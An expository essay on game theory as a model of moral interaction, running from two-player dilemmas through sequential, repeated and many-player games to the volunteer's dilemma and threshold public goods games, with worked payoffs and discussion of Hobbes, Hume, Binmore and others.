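# Sequential, many-player and incomplete-information games as models of moral interaction

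## Two-player payoff tables and what they leave out

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid its foundations in a 1944 treatise. Moral philosophers use it because many moral problems involve choices of this kind, such as whether to keep a promise, carry one's share of a common burden, or trust a stranger. They often draw such a problem as a small table in which two people each choose once between two acts. Richer models build on this table by dropping some of its assumptions. In sequential games, some players move after seeing what others did. Other games have many players, and in games of incomplete information the players do not know one another's motives. The economist John Harsanyi developed a method for analysing games of incomplete information in 1967–68.

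### Two soldiers at a mountain pass

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a now classic example in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) assigns numerical payoffs to it. Two soldiers man mortars at a pass as the enemy advances. If both stay, they halt the advance but almost surely suffer injuries. If both flee, the enemy takes the pass and captures them. If only one flees, he has just enough time to escape, while the one who stays dies holding off the enemy. Each must decide without seeing what the other does. In each cell below, Soldier 1's payoff comes first.

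| | Soldier 2 stays | Soldier 2 flees |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 stays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Soldier 1 flees** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are utilities, which represent each soldier's preferences among the outcomes. For the basic argument, only the ranking matters. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, points out that replacing a player's highest number with 12,468 would leave the game unchanged. The distances between the numbers matter when a player is unsure what will happen, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to give those distances a meaning. On their reading, a soldier with the payoffs above is indifferent between a joint stand for certain (worth 2) and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of escaping alone (worth 3) and a one-third chance of dying alone (worth 0).

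If Soldier 2 stays, Soldier 1 gets 3 by fleeing and 2 by staying. If Soldier 2 flees, Soldier 1 gets 1 by fleeing and 0 by staying. Fleeing is better for Soldier 1 in both cases, so it strictly dominates staying. The same reasoning applies to Soldier 2, so both flee and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had stayed.

Joint flight is also the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. (John Nash proved that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between their options.) A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Game theorists call the helpful act "cooperating" and the other "defecting", whatever the story. The values in the soldiers' table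 are a common choice, referred to here as the "standard payoffs": 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

### Stag hunt and chicken

Rearranging the same four payoffs produces two other games. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions*, a textbook chapter, gives the everyday example of group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

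| Game | Both cooperate | Lone defector | Both defect | Lone cooperator | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | One cooperates, the other defects |

Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2*p* and defecting has 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the player believes. In the stag hunt, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3*p* and defecting has *p* + 1, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. In chicken, cooperating has an expected payoff of *p* + 1 and defecting has 3*p*, so cooperating is better only when *p* is below one half. A player who is confident that the other will cooperate therefore has a reason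 to cooperate in the stag hunt, but a reason to take advantage of the other by defecting in chicken.

All three games are social dilemmas because players do better if all cooperate than if all defect, but temptation or fear gives each a reason to defect. The prisoner's dilemma has both. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates (temptation), and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects (fear). The stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only temptation.

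### Explaining morality and justifying it

With the standard payoffs, a soldier who stays gives up 1 on his own scale and adds 2 on his comrade's, whatever the comrade does. Each soldier therefore chooses between benefiting himself and benefiting the other, and both prefer the result of two generous choices to that of two selfish ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), this feature led the philosopher David Gauthier and others to think that the game reveals something important about the nature of morality.

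Cooperation between the two players is not always right, though, because it may harm other people. *Where Do Norms Come From?*, Sunstein's review of Ullmann-Margalit's book, highlights the book's example of antitrust law. Competing firms would all profit from agreeing to keep prices high, but the law deliberately keeps them in a prisoner's dilemma to protect their customers.

Philosophers use the tables both to explain moral norms and to justify them. Ullmann-Margalit uses them to explain. A promise to stay is not enough, since a soldier with a reason to flee has the same reason to break the promise. A shared commitment to keeping promises, and to punishing those who break them, can keep the soldiers in place as a chain to the mortar would. Sunstein reports that Ullmann-Margalit extends the account to paying income tax, voting, and not cutting across a neighbour's well-tended lawn. The book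 offers no historical evidence for these explanations. Its method is "rational reconstruction", a plausible story of how a norm could have arisen, and Sunstein suggests that it might be simpler to leave out origins and discuss only what norms do.

Explaining why a norm persists does not justify it. To justify a norm is to show that people have good reason to accept it, for instance because each of them does better with it than without it. But people can keep almost any norm in place, including a destructive one, if enough of them are willing to punish deviation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's ethics entry cites game-theoretic explanations of honour killing, which are not read as a defence of it. According to these explanations, the practice may deter slights from outsiders by signalling that a group will take revenge.

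Braithwaite (1955) was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, and he was looking for a justification. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the text of an inaugural lecture given in Cambridge on 2 December 1954, he set out to arbitrate between two neighbours, Luke, who improvises jazz on the trumpet, and Matthew, who plays classical piano. According to a review in The Spectator (1955), both men are free only for the same hour each day, and each can hear everything in the other's flat above the level of conversation. The question is how to divide the playing time fairly.

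As in chicken, the game has two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one man plays while the other keeps quiet. Luke's worst outcome is both men playing at once, whereas Matthew's is neither playing. Since Matthew is hurt less when both play, he can threaten it more effectively, and Braithwaite's solution gives him the larger share of the playing time.

To reach that result, Braithwaite had to compare Luke's gains with Matthew's, but utilities measured separately for two people have no common unit. He supplied one by assuming that certain changes of strategy benefit both men equally, and defended this with the geometry of a parabola. Suppes (1958), reviewing *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the attempt but doubted that the two men would care much about geometry when deciding whether to take the arbitrator's advice. Someone could also accept every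 step of the mathematics and still deny, on moral grounds, that a higher tolerance for noise entitles Matthew to more time to play.

### Do the payoffs already contain morality?

Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that authorities on game theory have disputed whether the prisoner's dilemma is an appropriate tool for thinking about moral theory. The economist Ken Binmore is the best-known critic, and Lehtinen (2011) examines his argument in detail in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*.

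In this argument, utilities are supposed to reflect everything that motivates a player, including loyalty, guilt and a sense of fairness. Suppose a soldier stays at his mortar out of loyalty, knowing that his comrade will stay too. Then he prefers standing together to escaping alone, so a table that gives him 3 for escaping and 2 for the joint stand is wrong, and he was never in a prisoner's dilemma. If the table is right, his moral concerns are already included in the payoffs and he will flee. In either case, no "moral" choice can go against the payoffs. Binmore concluded that the long-running dispute over the dilemma rests on "the simplest of misunderstandings".

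Lehtinen accepts most of this, including the claim that a person who cooperates was not in a true prisoner's dilemma. But he rejects Binmore's further idea that a player's choices *define* the payoffs. Both soldiers prefer standing together to fleeing together, but neither can choose between those two outcomes in the game, so their choices in it cannot reveal that preference. Hausman agrees that choices cannot define preferences, and treats utilities as a person's evaluation of the outcomes, all things considered.

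The same reasoning raises a problem for Ullmann-Margalit. Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, objects that a norm of honour changes what the soldiers want, and so dissolves their dilemma rather than solving it. Soldiers who already care about honour do not face the dilemma, and purely self-interested soldiers cannot escape it, so Piper argues that the dilemma alone cannot show where the norm came from. That seems right, and it leaves Ullmann-Margalit with an account of what the norm does once people have it.

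Payoff tables can still be useful for ethics, because their numbers can also stand for something narrower than utility. The economist Jörgen Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, calls a description of the possible moves and their material consequences, such as money won or lost, a "game protocol". It becomes a game only when someone adds the players' preferences, so one protocol can correspond to many games. In Weibull's example, one person proposes either an even split of some money or a 90/10 split, and the other may reject the uneven offer and leave both with nothing. Two people can rank the three possible outcomes in 36 ways (six each, leaving out ties). Weibull argues that experimenters who report that their subjects violated game theory have usually fixed the protocol but only guessed at the preferences.

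We can treat the standard payoffs as material and add a motive by hand. Suppose a soldier feels guilty if he deserts a comrade who stayed, which lowers his utility for escaping alone from 3 to 3 − γ and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. If γ is 1.5, escaping alone is worth 1.5, less than the 2 he gets from a joint stand. If both soldiers are like this, the material table is still a prisoner's dilemma, but they are playing a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that his comrade stays, staying is worth 2*p* and fleeing is worth (3 − γ)*p* + (1 − *p*), so he does better to stay when *p* is greater than 1/γ. With γ at 1.5, he must be more than two-thirds sure that his comrade will stay.

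Guilt is only one of the motives a payoff table can leave out. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, starts from the same table and considers an agent who judges each act by what would happen if everyone did it. Cooperating then scores 2 and defecting scores 1, so this agent cooperates without needing any trust. Istrate grants that one could include such motives in the utilities, but thinks keeping them explicit may matter to people who build artificial agents.

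A modeller who represents motives separately can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing a suitable γ, so the model explains little without independent evidence of what the players care about. Weibull therefore wants experimenters to find out their subjects' preferences instead of assuming them.

### Order, numbers and hidden motives

Even with the right motives written in, a two-player table omits three things that matter morally.

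One thing a two-player payoff table leaves out is the order of moves. A woman helps a friend move house on Saturday, and the friend promises to help her the Saturday after. The friend decides whether to keep that promise after the woman has already helped. A table that has them choose at the same moment omits this difference between their positions.

Two-player payoff tables also leave out how many people are involved. A taxpayer who cheats is one among millions, and no one else loses enough to notice, whereas the mortarman who flees leaves one particular man to die.

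The table also leaves out ignorance of other people's motives. A traveller in a railway station asks a stranger to watch a suitcase. The traveller knows the stranger could guard the suitcase or steal it, but has no idea whether the stranger would feel bad about stealing it. Textbook analyses avoid this problem by assuming that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

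In a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) distinguishes incomplete information from imperfect information, which is easily confused with it. A player has *imperfect* information when he has not seen some earlier move in the game, including a move by chance. He has *incomplete* information when he does not fully know the game itself, such as another player's payoffs, options or knowledge.

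The mortarmen's table already covers imperfect information, because the game would be the same if Soldier 1 decided first and Soldier 2 then decided without seeing Soldier 1's choice. The table cannot show incomplete information, where players do not fully know the game they are in. Game theory had dealt almost entirely with players who do know, and in 1967 Harsanyi considered this a major deficiency.

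The deficiency doesn't matter for a purely selfish soldier, since fleeing is his best move whoever is at the other mortar. But a soldier who would feel guilt wants to stay if his comrade will, and the comrade's choice depends on a conscience that the first soldier cannot observe.

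## When one party acts first

When one player acts after the other, as with the two friends moving house, game theorists draw the exchange as a tree. Each point where someone chooses is a node, the options are branches leading out of it, and every path ends in a payoff for each player. We assume for now that both players know the whole tree, including each other's payoffs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory and ethics gives the example of Claudia and Laura, who have exchanged promises. Claudia moves first and either performs her part or defects. Laura sees what Claudia did, then either performs her own part or defects. With the standard payoffs, this is a sequential prisoner's dilemma with four possible paths.

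| Claudia | Laura | Claudia's payoff | Laura's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs | Performs | 2 | 2 |
| Performs | Defects | 0 | 3 |
| Defects | Performs | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |

We can solve the game by starting with the last move and working back, a method game theorists call "backward induction". If Claudia has performed, Laura gets 3 by defecting and 2 by performing. If Claudia has defected, Laura gets 1 by defecting and 0 by performing. Laura therefore defects in both cases. Claudia can work this out before she moves, so she knows she will get 0 if she performs and 1 if she defects. She defects, Laura does the same, and each ends with 1.

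Claudia defects for a different reason than the soldier at the mountain pass, who does better to flee whatever his comrade does. If Claudia could count on Laura to copy her, she would get 2 by performing and only 1 by defecting, so she would perform. Laura's freedom to betray her leaves them both worse off, and Laura would gain if she could give up that freedom.

### The Foole and the two farmers

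Hobbes (1651) described this problem long before anyone drew it as a game tree. In "Of Other Laws of Nature", a chapter of *Leviathan*, a character called the Foole makes the case for defecting. The Foole admits that people make covenants and that breaking one is unjust. But since each man is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable. Hobbes restricts the question to covenants in which one party has already performed, or in which some power can compel performance. In the first case, the Foole is in Laura's position after Claudia has kept her promise.

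In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume (1740) looks at the same exchange from the first mover's side. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and each would profit from the other's help with the harvest. They feel no kindness for each other. The farmer whose help is needed first doesn't expect his neighbour to return it out of gratitude, so he doesn't help, and his neighbour doesn't help him the next day. Both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

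Nobody in Hume's story betrays anyone. The Foole's reasoning causes harm before he can act on it, because other people anticipate it. Even if Claudia thinks the Foole is quite wrong about promises, she still does better to defect if she expects Laura to agree with him.

### A conscience in the second mover

Now give Laura the soldiers' guilt cost of 1.5, so that betraying a Claudia who has performed is worth only 1.5 to her (any cost above 1 would lead to the same result). The other payoffs stay as they were. In particular, Laura feels no guilt about defecting on a Claudia who defected first, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka would class as a defensive violation of the covenant and not an offensive one. Backward induction then runs as follows:

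1. If Claudia has performed, Laura gets 2 by performing and 1.5 by defecting, so she performs.
2. If Claudia has defected, Laura gets 0 by performing and 1 by defecting, so she defects.
3. Claudia therefore gets 2 by performing and 1 by defecting, so she performs, and Laura follows.

This reasoning holds even if Claudia is entirely selfish, as long as she knows about Laura's conscience. But the person with the conscience has to move second. If Laura moved first, a selfish Claudia would betray her if she cooperated, and Laura, foreseeing this, would defect despite her capacity for guilt. Moving at the same time would not help either, since a selfish Claudia would defect whatever she expected Laura to do.

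Seeing the other's move also removes a need for trust, because Laura knows what Claudia has done before she chooses. Two soldiers who would each suffer this much guilt had to be more than two-thirds sure the other would stay before staying made sense.

The version with guilt also exposes a weakness in the idea of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Laura plans to defect whatever Claudia does, and Claudia therefore defects. Claudia cannot gain by changing alone, since performing would get her 0 instead of 1. Laura cannot gain by changing alone either, because defecting is her best response to Claudia's defection. So mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium, even though it depends on a plan that Laura would not want to carry out if Claudia performed.

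Reinhard Selten's 1975 definition of a subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans. A subgame consists of a node and everything that can follow from it. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. In the game with guilt, only the equilibrium in which both women perform is subgame perfect.

The appeal to guilt as a reply to the Foole belongs to a long tradition of arguing that injustice harms the unjust more than they think. Plato held that it corrupts the soul, and Henry Sidgwick wrote of the internal sanctions of duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's ethics entry, it is doubtful that such harms are always, or even usually, large enough. The guilt has to outweigh the gain from betrayal, so if the stakes in Laura's game were ten times higher, a guilt penalty of 1.5 would no longer stop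 her. A Foole who feels no guilt also won't start to feel it after learning that other people do.

### Trust games and centipedes

In the trust game, an investor starts with a sum of money and may pass any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor passes, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. In the simplest version, the investor has one dollar and either keeps it or passes it on. If she passes it, the trustee holds three dollars and either keeps them all or returns two. The investor can end with 1, 0 or 2, the same payoffs Claudia can get when Laura either defects or copies her. A trustee who cares only about money keeps the three dollars, and an investor who foresees this passes nothing.

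The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma observes that we would call the investor's cooperative move in this game generous, or perhaps calculated, and the trustee's fair. Only the investor can show trust, and the trustee can at most turn out to have deserved it.

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game, which spreads this kind of exchange over many turns. In one version, two players take turns removing either one or two bills from a stack of one-dollar bills. The game ends when someone takes two or the stack runs out, and both keep what they have taken.

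Suppose the stack has five bills and each of the first three turns removes one. Two remain, and the second player will take both, because that leaves her with $3 rather than the $2 she would have by taking one. On the third turn, then, the first player can finish with $3 by taking two bills or $2 by taking one, so he takes two. The same reasoning applies to the second turn and then the first, so the first player should take two dollars immediately, leaving his opponent with nothing and three dollars on the table. With a stack of a hundred, they would abandon $98, though real players rarely do this.

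But if the first player takes a single bill, the second player has seen him make a move that backward induction rules out. The argument for taking two bills depends on his being rational on his next turn, so it is unclear what she should now believe about him.

In *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022) work through a three-move centipede game. The first player can stop or continue, then the second player can, and then the first player again.

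| How the game goes | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 2 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 1 | 3 |
| First player stops on the last move | 4 | 2 |
| Both always continue | 3 | 5 |

On the last move the first player prefers 4 to 3 and would stop. The second player would therefore stop before him, taking 3 instead of 2, so the first player should stop at once, taking 2 instead of 1. If he continues anyway, the second player may suspect that he will do so again, against his own interest. If she gives this probability *q*, continuing is worth 2 + 3*q* to her, which is at least 3 if *q* is one-third or more. The first player can anticipate her suspicion. If he thinks there is at least a one-third chance that she will continue, continuing is at least as good for him as stopping, because he can stop on the last move and collect 4. The backward induction paradox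 is that he then has a rational motive for the move that was supposed to be irrational.

The paradox arises only if a player moves more than once. Asheim and Brunnschweiler show this by giving the last move to a third person with the same payoffs as the first. If the second player treats the other two people's conduct as independent, she learns nothing about the third from the first player's choice, however odd it was, and backward induction still works. Claudia and Laura each move once, so the paradox gives no reason to doubt backward induction in their case. The same is true of Hume's farmers, unless they expect to need each other again.

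Game theorists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether rational players must stop at once in longer games. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (Aumann 1995) proves that play follows backward induction if the players' rationality is common knowledge. Binmore, who had questioned backward induction in 1987, maintained that rational players would not necessarily stick to their backward-induction strategies once someone had departed from them. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny 1995) constructs a game in which the players cannot keep a common belief in one another's rationality along every path. Departing from subgame-perfect play can then be rational, even for players who started with that common belief.

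Part of the dispute was about what players would do at nodes they never reach. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) proves that the game ends on the first turn, without assuming rationality at those nodes. It assumes only common knowledge, at the start, that players choose rationally whenever they actually get to move. If the last turn that play could reach were not the first, the player who moved just before it would have known that the game would end there and would have got more by ending it one turn sooner. Failing to do so would have been irrational, which contradicts the assumption.

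The proof is convincing, but it describes players who will never see a surprising move. A player who has just seen one knows that the assumption has failed, and the theorem doesn't cover what she should believe instead. Binmore later accepted, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted. Binmore's original point still seems more useful for ethics. People who receive an unexpected kindness partway through a long relationship may reasonably wonder whether more will follow, and the chance that they will wonder this can make the kindness worth offering.

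### Meeting again

Hobbes answered the Foole without appealing to guilt. He argued that people survive only with the help of confederates, and that a man who breaks his covenant shows them he thinks it reasonable to do so. They would keep him in their society only by mistake, which he cannot reasonably count on. Hume had a similar remedy for the farmers. Each learns to help the other without any real kindness, because he foresees that his neighbour will return the service to keep the exchange going. Hume adds that someone who makes a promise accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it.

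Both arguments depend on there being a future, and it matters how the players think that future ends. Suppose Claudia and Laura play the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, choosing at the same moment, for exactly ten rounds. In the tenth they have nothing left to protect, so both defect. Their conduct in the ninth cannot then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. (Small doubts about the other player's motives can block this argument, but here the players have none.)

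Kavka pointed out that a known upper limit on the number of rounds seems to undermine cooperation in the same way. A shopkeeper and a customer can be sure they will never do business more than a trillion times. If such a limit were enough to rule out cooperation, no finite relationship between selfish people could support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that standard models also assume that the players know the chance of continuing at every stage. Under both assumptions, the shopkeeper and customer must know today exactly when their last sale will take place, whereas real people know only that their dealings will end at some point.

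A simple way to model this is to suppose that, after every round, another follows with a fixed probability δ. The same mathematics applies if the game never ends but players value each round at δ times the one before. Let both players follow a policy of permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting for ever after. With the standard payoffs, a player who always cooperates expects

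2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of

3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good as defection when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The defector gains 1 today and loses 1 in each later round, and the discounted losses add up to at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2.

The threat is also believable, because once retaliation has begun, each player expects the other to defect and does best by defecting too. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Below one-half, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. At one-half, cooperation becomes possible, along with many other patterns of play.

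The folk theorem describes how many equilibria an infinitely repeated game can have. It uses each player's reservation value, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, this value is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. According to the theorem, if the players care enough about the future, the repeated game has an equilibrium with any average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that give every player more than her reservation value.

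In the basic proof, the other players hold anyone who departs from the agreed pattern to her reservation value forever. In many games that would hurt the punishers too, so they might prefer not to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that two sufficiently patient players can still sustain any such averages in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They punish for a limited number of rounds, and a player who fails to punish is punished in turn. With three or more players, the proof needs a further condition, which makes it possible to reward players for having punished.

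### Innocent and guilty partners

Permanent retaliation works between two people who keep meeting. In a town, Claudia may deal with Laura once and with someone else next time, so the penalty has to come from third parties, as it does in Hobbes's argument. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a rule for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Humean strategy. A person following it performs if her current partner is innocent and defects if her partner is guilty. A person becomes guilty by defecting on an innocent partner.

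Under Sugden's rule, a player who punishes a cheat by refusing to perform remains innocent. If every defection made a player guilty, she would become a target herself. When everyone else follows the rule, an innocent player who betrays another gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so the threshold is again one-half.

But if guilt lasts forever, a guilty player has no reason to keep performing for innocent people who will always defect on her. Marietta Leina (2024), in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, describes Sugden's rule for a related game in which one member of each pair can bear a cost to give the other a larger benefit. Under this rule, a guilty player can make amends by helping someone in good standing, which puts her in good standing too. With the standard payoffs, a guilty player who makes amends now rather than one round later gives up 1 today (getting 0 instead of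 1) and gains 2 in the next round (getting 2 instead of 0). This too is worthwhile when δ is at least one-half.

Hobbes would have rejected the rule as it stands. He thought it was against reason to break a promise even to people who habitually break their promises to others. If a man's faults are serious enough to release us from a covenant with him, he wrote, they should have stopped us from making it. On his view, the innocent should refuse to deal with the guilty. Refusal can deter the Foole just as well, without anyone having to break a promise.

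One objection to the whole approach is that it allows too many equilibria. Universal defection is an equilibrium however patient the players are, and arrangements that most people would call exploitation can be equilibria too. Suppose Claudia performs in every round, while Laura performs in two rounds out of three and defects in the third. Claudia averages 4/3 per round and Laura 7/3. Each would get only 1 per round from permanent defection, so if they are patient enough, the threat of it keeps Claudia performing on these terms.

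Defenders of the approach can reply that they set out only to show that keeping covenants can be rational, which the folk theorem establishes. They can explain why a community arrives at one equilibrium and not another by pointing to its history or to what its members find salient. Hume thought that people settle into conventions by gradual trial and error, and the economist Thomas Schelling showed how an option that stands out can draw people towards it. These replies help explain how a practice of keeping promises could arise and last, but they do not justify Laura's treatment of Claudia, which is just as stable. In a community where everyone defects, the Foole is also right about his own interests.

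The other main objection is that Sugden's rule requires people to know whether their partner has ever defected and whether the victim was innocent at the time, which becomes harder as a community grows. Suppose others learn of a defection with probability *q*, and treat the defector as innocent if they don't. The expected future loss shrinks to *q*δ/(1 − δ), and cooperation now requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). If only one betrayal in four is discovered, δ must be at least 0.8. Hobbes insisted that nobody can reasonably rely on other people's errors, but a Foole in a large city might estimate quite well how often they occur.

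Communities can sustain cooperation with less information if they punish indiscriminately. Marietta Leina describes work by Gabriele Camera and Alessandro Gioffré on "contagious" punishment, which does not require public records of who did what. A player who meets a defector starts defecting on later partners, who then do the same, until the breakdown reaches the person who started it. Fear of this can keep everyone cooperating. But the punishment also hits innocent players, and a single defection, even an accidental one, can end cooperation throughout the community.

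## When many people share one outcome

The townspeople who punish a cheat still deal with one another in pairs, so each betrayal has one victim. But with pollution, tax evasion and overgrazing, one person's act slightly changes the outcome for everybody. A player's best choice can also depend on how many of the others cooperate, which in a group of a hundred could be anywhere from none to ninety-nine.

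### Schelling's curves

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied groups in which everyone faces the same choice between two acts and only the number of people choosing each act matters. His opening example is ice hockey players who went without helmets because everyone else did. One player said that if the league required helmets, they would all wear them and nobody would mind.

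Schelling plotted two curves, showing what a player gets by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators rises from left to right. In an n-player prisoner's dilemma, the defection curve is higher throughout, so defecting is always better for the individual player. Both curves rise because everyone benefits when others cooperate. The right end of the cooperation curve is higher than the left end of the defection curve, so everyone is better off when all cooperate than when all defect.

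The public goods game is the usual example. Suppose four people have 20 units each and can either keep them or put them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they gave. Each gift of 20 therefore becomes 32, or 8 for each person.

| Number of others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for keeping | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
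| Payoff for giving | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |

Each row of payoffs is one of Schelling's curves. Keeping is better by 12 in every column, so the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give, which leaves everyone with 20. If all four gave, each would have 32, while a lone free rider among three givers would get 44. A person who gives loses 12 and adds 24 to the others' combined payoff. The ratio of loss to benefit is the same for a soldier who stays at his mortar under the standard payoffs. The game is a dilemma whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. Below 1, giving reduces the total, and above the number of players, a giver gets back more than she put in.

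Schelling paid special attention to the smallest group that gains by cooperating when nobody else does, and called its size *k*. In this game, two givers would end with 16 each, less than the 20 they started with, but three would end with 24 each. So *k* is 3, and three of the players could gain by signing a contract to give, even if they resented the fourth for not giving.

How *k* changes as the population grows depends on the good. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to keep each share of the cost small, however many others use the light for free. But if enough whalers hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can gain by holding back. The public goods game lies between these cases. With a multiplier of 1.6, the givers must make up more than 1/1.6 of the group, or at least 63 people out of a hundred. The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that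 larger groups fall further short of supplying the collective goods they want, which fits the whalers better than the lighthouse.

A lone free rider in the four-player game leaves the other three with 24 each, more than if nobody had given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Philip Pettit's case of a lawless world where everyone disarms except one person, who can then subjugate the rest. Pettit's "foul dealer", the person who stays armed, leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A soldier who flees while his comrade stays does the same to his comrade. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector always harms the other player in this way, so the game can make ordinary free riding look more like treachery than it is.

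### When one person is enough

Some tasks need only one person. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, describe commuters driving past a broken traffic signal. One phone call is enough to report it, but each driver would rather someone else made the call. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, gave this problem its name and its first formal treatment.

Suppose everyone gains *b* if at least one person acts, and each person who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. Neither option is dominant, because a driver is better off calling if nobody else will and driving on otherwise. With two players, this is a form of chicken. The game has equilibria in which only one particular person acts, but strangers in separate cars cannot agree on who that will be. We can instead look for an equilibrium in which everyone abstains with the same probability *q*.

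A person who acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who abstains gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others abstain too, so her expected payoff is *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). She is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.

Each person therefore abstains with probability (*c*/*b*) to the power 1/(*n* − 1), and the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*) to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If *c* is half of *b*, the results are as follows.

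| Group size | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

It seems odd that adding possible helpers makes help less likely. But for any one driver to be indifferent, the chance that all the *others* abstain must equal *c*/*b*, however many others there are. The chance that nobody at all acts is that fixed number multiplied by the driver's own chance of abstaining, which rises with the size of the group. (Nobody has to toss a coin. If people privately differ in how much acting would cost them, each can make a firm decision that the others cannot predict.)

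The equilibrium is also poor for the players. Each expects *b* − *c*, which is what she would get by making the call herself, so she gains nothing from the presence of others who could make it. Archetti concludes in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* that a group can protect itself by making failure more harmful. If the harm grows to ten times *c*, the chance that nobody in a group of ten acts falls from 46% to about 8%. Each person's expected loss stays at *c*, because the lower probability of the disaster offsets the greater harm.

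Laboratory experiments support only one of the theory's two predictions. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people volunteer less often in larger groups, as predicted. But according to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments typically do not find the predicted rise in the chance that nobody acts. Bergstrom and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that some people seem to want to be the one who helps. In their experiment, between 15% and 36% of subjects, depending on the cost and on whether donors were publicly recognised, volunteered at the first possible moment to help someone who had missed out on a bonus. If 15% of people are like this, the chance that a group contains none of them is about 20% for ten people and 0.03% for fifty, so someone would be more likely to help in a larger group.

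### When enough people must act

Many shared goods need more than one contributor but fewer than all. Suppose the four players' pot is worth nothing unless at least three of them give. If fewer do, their gifts are lost.

| Number of others who give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for keeping | 20 | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Payoff for giving | 0 | 0 | 24 | 32 |

Keeping is no longer always better, because if exactly two others give, a third gift is decisive and raises the giver's payoff from 20 to 24. The game now has two kinds of equilibrium in which players don't randomise: nobody gives, or exactly three people do. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* sets out the general version of this game, which biologists call an n-player stag hunt.

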